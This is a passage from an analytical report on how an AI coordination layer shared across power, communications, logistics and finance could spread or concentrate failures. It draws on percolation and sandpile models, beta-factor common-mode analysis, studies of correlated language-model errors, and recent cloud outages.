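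| Control sites that need a partner in each supplying infrastructure | Hub loss at collapse, if all four infrastructures supply the hub | Hub loss at collapse, if only power and communications do |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 60% | 60% |
| 25% | 32% | 44% |
| 50% | 19% | 34% |
| 75% | 11% | 28% |
| 100% | 4.4% | 23% |

The bottom right figure, 23 percent, is the same as the earlier table's threshold for three fully dependent networks. Logistics and finance depend on the hub but don't supply it, so they don't count towards n. They still collapse along with the other three networks. Just before the threshold, about 37 percent of their nodes are working. The hub can therefore serve more infrastructures without lowering the threshold, unless they also supply it.

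The share of control sites that need outside electricity can also change during an emergency. Batteries and generators may keep it close to zero on the first day. Suppose a hub has lost 30 percent of its nodes and its remaining sites have backup power and data links, so each infrastructure still has 59 percent of its nodes. As the backups run out, more sites come to depend on the grid and the public data network. When the share of dependent sites reaches about two thirds, all four infrastructures collapse, even without new damage.

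Generators that need refuelling would also make the layer depend on logistics, moving it towards the middle column. The same layer may therefore be harmless in a short outage and disastrous in a long one, although the model itself has no timescale.

### Dependency loops

So far the infrastructures have been linked only through the coordination layer, but power and communications also depend on each other directly. This creates a loop in which power needs the layer, the layer needs communications, and communications need power. The effect of this loop depends on which nodes are paired.

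Suppose substation 17 takes instructions from control site 402, which uses mast 88, which draws its electricity from substation 611. Substation 611 has its own control site, which uses another mast, and so on. If the pairs are random, the chain of dependencies may pass through most of the system before it returns to substation 17. A failure at any node on the chain stops all the others.

Bianconi and Dorogovtsev (2014) calculate the length of such a chain in *Percolation in networks of networks with random matching of nodes*. If each network has N nodes, the chain through a given node is equally likely to go round the loop any number of times from one to N. With 1,000 nodes per network, it goes round about 500 times on average, so one failed substation stops about half the nodes in all three networks before any of them breaks into fragments. Gao and colleagues estimate that an initial failure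 of about ln N nodes, or seven when N is 1,000, brings down almost everything. In very large networks, damage to an arbitrarily small share of nodes is enough to leave no giant component.

Matched pairs remove the problem. If substation 17's control site uses a mast that substation 17 powers, the chain of dependencies closes after one round and contains only three nodes. Bianconi, Dorogovtsev and Mendes (2014) prove in *Mutually connected component of network of networks with replica nodes* that, with such matching, the giant component depends on the networks themselves and their number, but not on whether the dependencies form loops. Three matched networks with k = 4 therefore tolerate a 23 percent loss in one of them, whether they form a chain or a triangle.

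Randomly matched loops can survive if enough nodes can work without their partners. *Robustness of a Network Formed of Spatially Embedded Networks* (Shekhtman, Berezin and colleagues, 2014) shows that losing a single node destroys such a system if the coupling fraction (the share of nodes that depend on partners) is above a certain limit. For a loop of random networks with k = 4, the paper's equations give a limit of about 72 percent. Just below the limit, about two thirds of the nodes in an undamaged system work, so there is little sign that it is close to collapse.

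In the square lattices that Shekhtman and colleagues studied, the maximum coupling falls quickly as each lattice depends on more of the others. Pairing only nearby nodes raises this maximum when each lattice has few dependencies, but makes almost no difference when each has about 15 or more.

In lattices without loops, keeping partners close together can also stop preventing abrupt collapse as the number of lattices grows. Two fully dependent lattices collapse gradually as long as partners are no more than about eight lattice steps apart. With 11 lattices, the collapse can be abrupt even when partners are at most one step apart.

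The design of an AI layer would affect which kind of matching applies. A controller installed at a substation, with its own radio link, is close to a matched pair. A remote data centre draws electricity from wherever it is located, and its instructions may pass through masts that depend on other substations. Its position in the loop is largely unrelated to the equipment it controls, so random matching is the better approximation. A layer run this way would rely on backup power and alternative data routes to stay below the maximum coupling.

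### A few controllers instead of a large network

The star model assumes that the hub has as many nodes as each infrastructure and that a control site fails when it is cut off from the hub's giant component. Neither assumption fits a layer that runs in ten data centres. *Cascading Failures in Smart Grids under Random, Targeted and Adaptive Attacks* (2022) describes a more suitable structure that Huang and colleagues proposed for power grids. In this structure, some communications nodes are operation centres, which control the power nodes, and the rest only relay messages. Each centre controls several power nodes, and a fixed number of centres control each power node.

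Suppose that ten data centres run the layer in the reference case, and that each can work without the others. Each centre controls a tenth of the nodes in every infrastructure, and a node stops if its centre fails. With k = 4, losing one centre leaves about 87 percent of each infrastructure working. Losing three leaves 65 percent, slightly more than the 59 percent that remains with the large one-way hub, because the surviving centres don't need to stay connected to one another. Losing eight leaves no giant component.

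Assigning each node to two centres can help or harm, depending on what the second one does. Suppose that three of the ten centres fail:

- If either centre can run the node, it stops only when both are down. The chance of this is 3/10 × 2/9, or about 7 percent, and 91 percent of each infrastructure keeps working.
- If the node needs both centres, for instance because one forecasts demand and the other chooses the response, 53 percent of nodes stop. Only 35 percent of each infrastructure keeps working.

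A diagram of the system would look the same in both cases, so an engineer can tell them apart only by knowing what each node does when it loses contact with one of its two centres.

With fewer controllers, each failure also stops more nodes at once. If a hub has 1,000 independent control sites, each out of service 1 percent of the time, about ten are down on a typical day, and the infrastructures lose about 1 percent of their nodes, plus a few that become cut off. A single data centre with the same reliability stops every dependent node in all four infrastructures 1 percent of the time, or more than three days a year, and causes no loss otherwise. The average number of stopped nodes is about the same, but only the single data centre makes joint failure routine. Ten centres make it very unlikely, provided that they fail independently rather than through a shared fault.

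Some simpler models exaggerate the danger of shared controllers by treating every dependency as mutual. *The combined effect of connectivity and dependency links on percolation of networks* (2011) divides the nodes of one network into groups that fail together, much like equipment under a common controller. Replacing n with the group size in the law for n networks gives the minimum density for such a network. With groups of 100, the network would need a mean degree of about 7.6 to have any giant component. But the model assumes that one failed substation disables the other 99 in its group, whereas a real controller that loses contact with one substation can normally keep running the rest.

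Other work models the physical side more realistically but keeps the large hub. In *Modeling and Analysis of Cascading Failures in Interdependent Cyber-Physical Systems* (2018), control nodes work only while they belong to their network's giant component, whereas physical nodes fail when overloaded. Each physical node still has its own control node, and the two depend on each other. This design would suit a layer of small AI models inside thousands of machines, if those models had to exchange data to work.

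A single AI controller, or several controllers on one cloud service, is better modelled as a few centres on which the infrastructures depend, with mostly one-way dependency. The data centres depend in turn on the grid and the data network once their reserves run out. The five-network law is useful mainly as a worst case, and Gao and colleagues describe it as a bound for networks that are only partially dependent. None of these models fits separate firms that run copies of the same AI model on their own computers, because their systems have no hub and no dependency links between them.

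## One fault in every infrastructure at the same time

A single flaw in a shared AI model could stop the controllers of all four infrastructures, even if none of the infrastructures depends on another. Cascade models that follow failures along dependency links leave out such common-mode failures.

### Cascade, shared cause or coincidence

Several failures in quick succession may be a cascade, share a cause or be a coincidence. CityNews' *The Outage Flu of 2026* (2026) lists four large failures within four weeks. A power fault hit a Google Cloud data centre in London on 20 October, and Microsoft's email service failed on 12 November. A router replacement grounded flights across the United States on 13 November, and a hardware bug slowed payments at JPMorgan Chase on 16 November. The causes were separate, so the timing alone is not evidence of a cascade.

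Such clusters occur fairly often by chance. One tracker counted 18 major outages at four cloud companies between January and 10 November 2026, according to Financial Express' *Microsoft, AWS, Google Cloud* (2026). If outages at that rate were independent, about 12 percent of three-week periods would contain three or more.

The right remedy depends on which explanation is correct. Batteries at phone masts stop a blackout from spreading to the phone network, but they don't help if the grid and the phone company run the same faulty software. Using different software at the two companies protects against the shared fault, but a mast without batteries still loses power when its substation fails.

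### The beta factor

Reliability engineers often describe shared faults with the beta-factor model. It assumes that a share β of each copy's failures comes from causes that hit every copy at once. If each copy fails with probability Q in a year, the probability that all n copies fail is approximately

P = βQ + [(1 − β)Q]ⁿ.

The first term is the probability of a shared failure, and the second is the probability that all n copies fail separately. The table applies the formula to controllers that each have a 1 percent chance of failing in a year.

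| Number of controllers | All fail, β = 0 | All fail, β = 0.05 | All fail, β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |
| 2 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,700 | 1 in 100 |
| 3 | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 2,000 | 1 in 100 |
| 4 | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 2,000 | 1 in 100 |

In the reference case, with one controller for each infrastructure, a β of 0.05 makes joint failure 50,000 times more likely than if the controllers failed independently. Adding controllers beyond the second barely reduces the risk, because the shared term βQ doesn't depend on the number of controllers, n.

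The table also understates the difference in timing. Four independent failures in the same year would rarely overlap, and the chance of all four falling on the same day is about 1 in 49 million. A shared fault can stop all four infrastructures within minutes.

An operator cannot estimate β from its own records, because each controller fails about once in 100 years whatever the value of β. The chance that at least one of the four fails in a given year drops from 3.9 to 3.8 percent, since some of the failures now coincide. The four operators would also learn little from combining their records, because a joint failure is expected only once in 2,000 years. In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli argue similarly that, at the reliability life-critical software needs, no experiment can justify assuming that separately written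 versions fail independently.

The model is also crude because it assumes that a shared cause hits either one copy or all of them. It cannot represent a flaw that stops the bank and the phone network but leaves the other two running.

### Why a copy is a poor backup

Backup hardware works because two computers rarely wear out on the same day. A design flaw, however, is in every copy from the start. *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* makes the same distinction, noting that the success of redundant hardware does not automatically carry over to software.

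Suppose a controller has a 0.6 percent chance of a hardware failure in a year and a 0.4 percent chance of meeting an input that its AI model handles badly. With a second computer running the same model, the chance that hardware faults disable both machines is 0.0036 percent. But the backup receives the same bad input and makes the same mistake, so the total risk only falls from 1 percent to about 0.4 percent. A third or fourth copy would barely reduce it further.

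Language models are a partial exception because they often choose their words with some randomness, so a second run may avoid an error the first made. This gives little protection if the flaw makes the error likely on every run.

### Programs written separately

Using different software should lower β, but separately written programs can still contain the same mistakes. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested this with 27 programs written by students at two American universities. Each student worked alone from the same specification for a simple anti-missile system, which used radar data to decide whether to launch an interceptor. A program entered the experiment only after passing 200 random tests.

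The researchers then ran all 27 programs on the same million random cases and counted a failure if any of a program's 241 outputs differed from those of a carefully checked reference program. Six programs never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9 percent of cases. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 cases, when their individual failure rates would have produced only about 126 such cases if failures were independent. Eight programs failed together on two of the cases.

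About half of the faults involved two or more programs. Four students, for example, assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles was the same as comparing the angles themselves, which fails when a computer rounds its numbers. In the preliminary analysis, all the common faults involved programs from both universities, so using students from different universities didn't prevent shared mistakes. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem may be harder than others, so different people go wrong in the same places.

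The programs were short, and most of the programmers had little professional experience. Knight and Leveson caution that the result may not extend to other applications. They conclude that a system with multiple versions may be less reliable than the theory predicts, not that multiple versions are useless. Proponents of the method criticized the experiment so persistently that Knight and Leveson published *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*.

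In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI systems that write software. They combined five coding tools with 23 models and three programming languages, and 48 of the 69 resulting programs passed the 200 tests. On a million cases, two or more programs failed on the same case 429 times, while 115 would be expected if they failed independently. Many of the failures came from one mistake, drawing a circle through three points where the specification required the smallest circle that contained them.

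Voting still helped because it removed the errors peculiar to one program, but it left the shared mistake almost untouched. The average program failed on 387 cases, while the average group of three using majority vote failed on 131. More than two thirds of the groups never failed. The rest averaged about 416 failures and never exceeded 419, although the worst single program failed 10,469 times.

Comparing two programs can also be useful without a vote. Knight and Leveson describe a Swedish railway system that turned the signals red whenever its two programs disagreed. An infrastructure controller could hand over to local controls when two models gave different commands, but this would not catch cases where both models made the same error.

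### How often language models make the same error

Firms that buy from different AI companies may get less independence than they expect. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) used multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards to measure how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong. On the first leaderboard, with 71 models and about 14,000 questions, this happened 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent if models chose randomly among the wrong options. On the second, with 349 models and about 12,000 questions, it happened 42 percent of the time, compared with 13 percent by chance.

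Models from the same company agreed with each other more often than models from different companies did. More accurate models also shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures. A cautious operator who chooses the best available model in each sector may therefore choose models with similar weaknesses.

These percentages measure agreement only when both models are already wrong, so they are not values of β, which also depends on how often one model is wrong when the other is. Some wrong answers are also more plausible than others, which raises agreement above chance even between models with little in common. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) examined 160 questions that all 37 of its models got wrong, and attributed some of their agreement to errors in the test.

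In a more recent study, *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) tested 38 models on ten benchmarks and corrected for tempting wrong answers. For every question, they used the other models' wrong answers to estimate how much agreement to expect between a pair. They then scored each pair's agreement from 0 (the expected level) to 1 (the maximum).

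The researchers measured how different two models were by compressing samples of their writing together, since text that shares many patterns compresses into a smaller file. The most similar pairs scored 0.167 for shared errors on the benchmarks, and the most different pairs scored 0.086, about half as much. Differences in the meaning of the models' answers had almost no relation to shared errors, so an operator who picks two models because they seem to say different things may gain little protection.

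Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, measured how much shared errors reduce the benefit of voting. Twelve models wrote programs for 224 problems, and the researchers let groups of three or five programs vote. Five-program groups raised average reliability from 0.88 to 0.91, which was 44 percent of the improvement that independent failures would have allowed. When all five programs came from repeated runs of the same model, the share fell to 24 percent.

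On ordinary tests, 66 percent of program pairs failed together significantly more often than chance. On tests of extreme or unusual inputs, which are more relevant to a controller that must handle a severe storm, 72 percent did. These percentages probably exaggerate the difference, because each problem had about twice as many tests of the second kind, and more tests make a given correlation easier to detect.

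In all these studies the models worked on the same tasks, so the measured correlations are better evidence about two controllers in the same sector than about controllers in different sectors. A grid controller and a freight controller receive different inputs, and a weakness that matters in one may never surface in the other. For all four infrastructures to fail at once, something such as a bad update, a corrupted data feed or an attacker's message would have to trigger the flaw in each of them.

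### Why operators may still choose the same model

Operators might all adopt one model even if they would be better off with different ones. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, show how this can happen in a model of hiring. Two firms choose one candidate each from the same pool, in random order. Each firm can rank candidates with a shared algorithm or with its own assessor, who is less accurate but makes independent errors. The argument runs as follows:

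1. If both firms use the algorithm, the firm that chooses second takes the next name on the same list. Any error in the list affects both.
2. Suppose the algorithm is just accurate enough that a firm whose rival uses it would do equally well with its own assessor.
3. A firm does better against a less accurate rival, which more often leaves good candidates behind. Both firms would therefore make better hires if both used their own assessors than if both used the algorithm.
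4. Now make the algorithm slightly more accurate. Each firm gains by adopting it whatever the other does, yet both still end up with worse hires than if neither had.

This loss can occur without a fault or emergency. Infrastructure operators would have a further reason to choose the same model, since each bears the losses from its own failures but little of the extra harm to society when they all fail together. A freight company choosing the most reliable model on the market has no reason to avoid it just because the grid operator uses it too.

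Later work qualifies the result even for hiring. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) puts an upper limit on the loss in a related hiring market and concludes that monoculture does not pose a grave risk there. Kim and colleagues also cite Peng and Garg, who argue that a common algorithm can benefit applicants on average because those who receive offers have more choice.

The harm may instead fall heavily on a few people. Kim and colleagues simulated 20 firms that each interviewed the top quarter of applicants for the same job. If the firms had ranked applicants at random, only about 0.3 percent would have received no interview. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model to rank them, about 20 percent received none.

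### Shared failures since 2024

A clear recent example of common-mode failure involved ordinary software. On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty configuration file to Windows computers that ran its software. Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million of them crashed, including machines at airlines, banks and hospitals. Each computer crashed because of the file it received, and none passed the fault to another.

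CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but computers that had already crashed often needed repair by hand, and it took about ten days to restore nearly all of them. Some of the disruption then spread. Delta Air Lines, for example, lost track of where its crews were and cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days. International Business Times' *Billions Lost to Server Outages in 2025* puts the total damage at $5 billion to $10 billion.

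The outage at Amazon Web Services (AWS) in October 2025 began with a single fault and then spread. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025) gives the sequence, in Pacific time:

1. At 11:48 pm, two of three redundant programs that updated internet addresses interfered with each other. One applied an outdated plan, and the other deleted that plan as obsolete. This left a large database service, DynamoDB, without an address in AWS's Northern Virginia region, and customers there could not open new connections to it.
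2. The system that manages AWS's physical servers relied on DynamoDB to keep its control over them. Virtual machines that were already running continued to work, but customers could not start new ones.
3. Engineers restored the address by 2:25 am. The management system then tried to regain control of so many servers at once that its attempts expired before it could complete them. The engineers had to limit incoming work and restart parts of the system, which took until 5:28 am.
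4. New virtual machines now started before their network connections were ready. Automatic health checks treated them as faulty and removed working capacity, until engineers disabled the automatic response at 9:36 am.
5. The disruption ended at 2:20 pm.

The original fault lasted a little over two and a half hours and the whole disruption about 14 and a half, so about four fifths of the disruption came after the first repair. The outage affected more than 1,000 companies, according to International Business Times. They all depended on AWS as a hub, so using different software at each company would not have prevented the disruption, though a second cloud provider might have. The backup copies inside AWS made the first fault possible, because it arose only when two of them ran at the same time.

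Microsoft's outage of 12 and 13 November 2026 affected more kinds of organization. CityNews reports that it disrupted email, calendars and online meetings in 74 countries and territories for about 24 hours. Police forces in Britain could not receive online crime reports, and some trading firms reported delays. The Indian airline IndiGo had trouble with email support, but its flights continued. Financial Express cites an estimate of $300 million to $500 million in insured losses. That is well below the CrowdStrike figure, although insured losses are only part of total damage.

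The Microsoft outage also combined a shared fault with propagation. CityNews attributes it to a hidden defect in Windows, a surge of traffic when Teams switched to backup capacity, and network gateways that were already out of service. Recovery was gradual, and some of the first repairs did not work as Microsoft expected.

Other failures that autumn were severe, but each was confined to one sector. A data-centre failure in Japan on 6 November interrupted services at 128 financial institutions with 3,430 branches for several hours, according to Kommersant's *Масштабные технические сбои в мире осенью 2026 года* (2026). Customers could not use cash machines, electronic transfers or online banking.

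None of these faults began in an AI model, and none is known to have caused a large power cut. They show that one fault can reach many sectors within hours, but the effect on each organization depends heavily on what it uses the shared system for. For example, an airline can still fly without email but may be unable to if it loses its crew schedules.

### When one shared system is safer

Sharing one model can still reduce the risk of joint failure, because that risk depends on Q as well as β. Four separate controllers with Q = 0.01 and β = 0.05 fail together about once in 2,000 years. To match this, four copies of one model, with β close to 1, would each have to fail only once in 2,000 years, making the shared model 20 times as reliable as the separate ones. If the separate controllers had a β of 0.25, the shared model would need to be only four times as reliable.

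Such improvements are plausible when one team maintains the system and learns from every customer's incidents. With four separate systems, each team may have to discover similar faults on its own. A central owner can also act everywhere at once. After the October outage, AWS switched off the faulty address-updating automation worldwide, so customers in other regions didn't have to do anything. AWS said it would repair the defect before turning the automation back on.

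Using a variety of systems can also mean including weaker ones. In the experiment by Nogueira and colleagues, groups of five programs from a single model averaged 0.94 reliability, compared with 0.91 for groups from several models. The single-model groups gained less from voting, but their programs were better to begin with. Part of this lead may come from selection, since strong models produced more programs that passed the initial tests and so could form more groups of five.

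Central repair is attractive because it is fast, but the same speed made CrowdStrike's faulty file so damaging. Staged updates are a compromise. Suppose 90 percent of bad updates are detected within a day. If the vendor updates one infrastructure first and waits a day, only 10 percent of bad updates reach all four. But the other three wait an extra day for any repair the update contains, which could be dangerous if attackers already know about the flaw.

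Staged rollout does little against a defect that stays hidden until rare conditions expose it. The AWS defect surfaced only when one program was unusually slow while another was deleting old plans. An AI model may likewise run for months in all four infrastructures before a storm or an attack exposes a flaw. By then every copy has the flaw, and the operators need a fallback that does not use the model.

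## Sharing load across infrastructures, and how much linking is best

A link between two infrastructures can spread a failure, but it can also carry load away from one. When a power station trips, a neighbouring grid can often supply the missing electricity, and nothing else fails. Percolation models leave out this benefit because their nodes carry no load. The sandpile model includes it. In the best-known study of two linked sandpiles, adding a few links made each network safer, but adding many more raised the risk again.

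### The sandpile, step by step

Load in the sandpile model comes in identical grains. On a network, the model runs as follows:

1. A grain lands on a randomly chosen node. A node with k links can hold k − 1 grains.
2. If the new grain takes the node over that limit, the node topples and sends one grain along each of its links.
3. Each grain has a small chance of disappearing on the way. Without this loss, the network would fill up.
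4. Neighbours that are now over their own limits topple too. The cascade ends when no node is over its limit, and then the next grain lands.

A node with three links topples on its third grain. If it is equally likely to hold zero, one or two grains, an arriving grain topples it one time in three, and the toppling sends out three grains. Each moving grain therefore sets one more in motion on average, which gives a branching factor of 1, the critical value. The actual factor is slightly lower because some grains disappear.

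The model reaches this state without tuning. A lightly loaded network has only small cascades, so grains build up until larger cascades remove them as fast as they arrive. Real grids may drift in a similar way. Brummitt, Hines and colleagues (2013) note in *Transdisciplinary electric power grid science* that upgrades provide a safety margin, but economic pressure can quickly use it up.

### Two linked sandpiles

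Brummitt, D'Souza and Leicht (2012), in *Suppressing cascades of load in interdependent networks*, joined two random networks of 2,000 nodes each. Every node had three links inside its own network, and a share c of the nodes also had one link to the other network. The researchers dropped 2 million grains of load onto the networks, and each grain had a 1 percent chance of being lost each time it moved. They counted a cascade as large if it caused more than 1,000 topplings in one network.

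As the number of links between the networks rose from two to about 150 (c from 0.001 to about 0.075), the probability of a large cascade in a given network fell by about 70 percent. With more links, the probability rose again.

The fall occurs because some load is diverted to the other network. At c = 0.075, one toppling causes on average 0.981 further topplings in its own network and 0.019 in the other. The sum is still 1, but the average within the original network is now slightly below the critical value, and the load that leaves usually causes only a small cascade in the other network. Large cascades that began in a network's own nodes became 80 percent rarer there.

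The later rise has two causes. More links give load more ways to return and let in more of the neighbour's large cascades. Each link also adds one grain of capacity to the node at each end, so the networks store more load for a large cascade to release.

Linking the networks can hardly change the total number of topplings. In the long run, one grain must disappear for every grain that lands. Since a moving grain disappears 1 percent of the time, each new grain leads to an average of 100 moves, or about 33 topplings at three links per node, whether or not the networks are linked. If there are fewer large cascades, more of the topplings must therefore happen in smaller ones. In the simulations, cascades of 100 to 150 topplings were most common at about c = 0.05. Those of up to about 50 became steadily more common as c increased, so an owner who judged the links by routine incidents might remove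 them.

The largest cascades across both networks combined also grew. To find out why, Brummitt and colleagues compared adding links with redirecting existing ones, using networks of 1,000 nodes each. Raising c from 0.005 to 0.1 by adding about 95 links enlarged these cascades by an average of about 205 topplings, close to the 190 grains of capacity the links added. Redirecting existing links, which kept total capacity the same, enlarged them by only 1.4 topplings, well within the noise. Most of the growth therefore comes from the extra load that fills the new capacity.

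Redirected links can still do harm, because they allow a single cascade to cause failures in both networks, which cannot happen without links. An earlier version of the work, *Sandpile cascades on interacting tree-like networks* (Brummitt, D'Souza and Leicht, 2010), found that cascades large in both networks, the more relevant count for joint failure, were more frequent with links than without.

The figure of 0.075 applies only to these networks. With 1,000 nodes in each, the best value was about 0.12, and with four internal links per node instead of three, it was about 0.2. Some networks have no intermediate best value. Turalska, Burghardt and colleagues (2019), in *Cascading failures in scale-free interdependent networks*, linked pairs of networks that had a few very well connected hubs. In several arrangements, large cascades in one network became rarer as c rose to about 0.2 or 0.3, after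 which their frequency levelled off, but large cascades across both networks still became more common. In most of Korkali and colleagues' simulations of a grid and its control network, more coupling simply reduced vulnerability.

### Two real grids and their owners

Brummitt and colleagues also ran the sandpile model on maps of two neighbouring power grids in the southeastern United States, with 439 and 504 nodes and eight links between them. They compared the grids with no links, with the existing eight and with 16. Adding links made the largest cascades in the 504-node grid smaller, as in the random networks, but made the largest cascades across both grids combined bigger by roughly the capacity the links added.

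Even 16 links connect only about 4 percent of the nodes, a smaller share than the best one in any of the random networks. The test covers only the range in which linking should help, so it can't show whether these grids have a point beyond which more links do harm. The researchers stopped at 16 because they had no principled way to add many more, given the grids' geography.

The owners of two linked networks may want different numbers of links between them. In a model of two random networks, large cascades were rarest at about c = 0.05 in the weaker network, whose nodes had three internal links, and at about c = 0.3 in the stronger one, whose nodes had four. The weaker network is harmed more because the cascades it receives are larger than those it sends, by 25 percent in theory and about 50 percent in a simulation. Its owner can add capacity as protection, but this makes the cascades it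 sends larger and gives the neighbour a reason to add capacity too. Brummitt and colleagues warn that this could lead to an arms race. The new capacity would also fill with load and make the worst combined cascade larger.

Differences in load have a similar effect. The 439-node grid carries about 70% as much power per node as its neighbour, so its owner would want fewer links and the neighbour's owner would want more. If cascades started 15 times as often per node in the smaller grid, the largest cascades spreading to the bigger grid over 16 links would match the largest that started there. Some linked grids in the region differ by more than that.

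A conflict remains even when the two networks are identical. Suppose that each of two unlinked grids has a 1 percent chance of severe failure in a year, so both fail in the same year once in 10,000 years. Linking them cuts each grid's risk by 70 percent, to 0.3 percent, but one in three of the remaining failures (an invented figure) now takes down both. Each owner sees a large improvement, but joint failure becomes ten times as likely, at once in 1,000 years.

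The links still reduce expected damage overall unless the extra harm from a joint failure is more than about 16 times the harm from a severe failure in one grid. But the owners would build them either way, because that extra harm falls mostly on others, such as hospitals with no neighbouring region to send patients to or repair crews with nobody to lend them equipment. A coordination layer that served both grids could account for joint failure, but only if someone included it in the layer's objective. A vendor that each owner paid to protect its own grid would have little reason to include it.

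### The objection from physics

In a sandpile model, load moves only to neighbouring nodes, but a failed power line changes currents and voltages throughout the grid. Brummitt, Hines and colleagues therefore wrote in 2013 that naive models based only on a grid's map "offer little insight". Two of them, Brummitt and D'Souza, had published the sandpile study a year earlier.

Brummitt and colleagues acknowledge in that study that sandpiles ignore the laws of electric circuits and the flow of power from generators to customers, but they note that sandpiles closely resemble some engineers' models of blackouts and that blackout sizes show similar power laws. They also checked the assumption that nodes with more links have more capacity. In the two real grids, each extra link at a node was associated with about 124 megavolt-amperes more power through it, although the number of links explained only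 30 percent of the variation. The 2010 version calls sandpiles "toy models" that are useful for showing what kinds of behaviour are possible.

The match with blackout sizes is fairly weak support for the model, because many different processes produce power laws. A model can have the right mix of small and large blackouts and still be wrong about how they spread. Changing the rule for spreading load and checking whether the trade-off remains is more informative.

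Scala, De Sanctis Lucentini and colleagues (2015), in *Cascades in interdependent flow networks*, did this. In their model, every line in a network starts with the same load, l, but capacities differ. When a line fails, its load spreads equally over all the surviving lines, near and far. This is a rough substitute for the long-range effects of real power flow. If a fraction f of the lines has failed, the others each carry l/(1 − f), and the cascade stops when

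f = P(l/(1 − f)),

where P(x) is the share of lines with capacity below x. If capacities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, this becomes f(1 − f) = l. The left side is never more than 0.25, so the network collapses once l passes that value. Half of the lines still work just before the collapse.

Scala and colleagues then let each network pass the other a fraction T of the load displaced by its failures. More sharing widened the range of loads at which both networks were safe and the range at which both collapsed, and narrowed the range at which only one collapsed.

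The table applies their equations to networks A and B with T = 0.5. Loads are scaled so that either network alone collapses at 100.

| Load on B | Load at which A collapses, with sharing | B's lines still working after A collapses, with sharing | B's lines still working after A collapses, without sharing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 130 | 59% | 89% |
| 80 | 115 | 0% | 72% |
| Same as A | 100 | 0% | 0% |

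Sharing load helps A in proportion to B's spare capacity at that moment. If B is lightly loaded, sharing raises A's limit by 30 percent and B survives A's eventual collapse, but if B is heavily loaded, the limit rises by half as much and B then collapses too. Sharing doesn't help if a heat wave loads both grids equally.

Scala and colleagues call the way the sandpile model moves electricity unrealistic but note that it leads to similar conclusions. Their own rule is also crude, since a line 1,000 kilometres away receives as much extra load as the one next to the fault. The agreement between two such different rules makes the trade-off more believable, but neither model can be used to work out how many links a real grid should have.

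### Freight cannot absorb electricity

Both models assume that either network can carry the other's load. *Dynamic Coupling Strategy for Interdependent Network Systems Against Cascading Failures*, a 2022 paper on networks that can offload to each other, also covers only networks that carry the same thing, such as transport networks whose passengers can switch between them. Two power grids meet this condition, but a port and a power grid don't, because spare lorries can't relieve an overloaded power line.

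In the four-sector reference case, a connection between the grid's controller and the port's may spread mistakes in both directions, but the port can't absorb the grid's surplus load. This removes much of the reason to link the sectors. The best value of c for two sandpiles is therefore almost no guide to how tightly an AI layer should couple power to logistics or finance.

Some goods can partly replace one another, such as gas and electricity for heating, an example from Scala and colleagues. When gas becomes expensive, households switch to electric heaters and the grid must meet the extra demand. The researchers had in mind future "energy hubs" that would convert one form of energy into another as needed. An AI layer could operate such hubs, and the table above would then apply to gas and power.

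The layer could also create a new shared load inside its own computers. İrsoy and Yağan (2026), in *Overload-Based Cascades in Multiplex Flow Networks with Partial Functionality*, model nodes that do several jobs with the same limited resources. Load from a failed job moves only to other nodes doing that job, but each job reduces the capacity left for the others. A node can keep doing job A as long as

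L_A + βL_B ≤ C_A,

where L_A and L_B are its loads from the two jobs, C_A is its capacity for job A, and β is the amount of that capacity each unit of job B uses up.

Suppose a server in the layer's data centre has a capacity of 70 for grid control. It carries 40 units of grid control and 30 of freight routing, so with β = 0.5 its grid-control load is 40 + 0.5 × 30 = 55. A port closure then forces ships to reroute, which raises the freight work to 70 units. The load becomes 40 + 0.5 × 70 = 75, which exceeds the capacity, so the server drops grid control even though nothing has happened on the grid. That work moves to other servers, which may be just as busy rerouting ships. The port closure has disrupted grid control through the shared servers, without any freight or electricity moving between networks.

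İrsoy and Yağan find that if an overload in one of a node's jobs stops all of them, stronger competition for resources only makes the system less robust. If jobs can stop separately, a stopped job frees capacity for the others, and the system withstands larger attacks. One job can then survive across the system after the other has collapsed everywhere. Operators of a shared layer would need to decide in advance which job should survive.

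An AI layer could also move load better than a sandpile, which sheds grains whether or not the neighbours have room. *Capacity-Aware Redistribution Control for Mitigation of Cascading Failures in Networks* (2026) describes a controller that first minimizes unserved load and then keeps the busiest surviving node as far below its limit as possible. Suppose a failed node must hand over 30 units, and its three neighbours have room for 5, 10 and 25. An equal split of 10 each would overload the first neighbour, but a controller with data on each neighbour's spare room can place all 30.

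If a second node with 30 units and the same neighbours fails at the same time, the neighbours must take on 60 units with room for only 40. Separate controllers might both count on the same room and overload all three neighbours. A single controller that saw both failures could deliberately cut 20 units and save the other 40. With such a controller, the safe amount of linking might be higher than in the sandpile model, provided the controller's information is right and its commands arrive in time.

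### Field trials of flexible computing

In the best-documented example of load sharing between sectors today, data centres relieve the power grid. When electricity is short, a data centre can slow or postpone some of its work, or send it to another region.

In May 2025, Colangelo, Coskun and colleagues tested this on 256 graphics processors at an Oracle data centre in Phoenix (*Turning AI Data Centers into Grid-Interactive Assets*, 2025). On two days of peak demand, their software cut the cluster's power use by 25 percent for three hours. It limited the processors' power, paused jobs or gave them fewer processors. Users had sorted the jobs into tiers by how much slowdown was acceptable, from none to 50 percent. Across 33 experiments with 212 jobs, the software met every power target and kept every job within its limit. The local utilities also required that the cluster not exceed its earlier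 power use once the reduction ended, because postponed work could cause a second peak.

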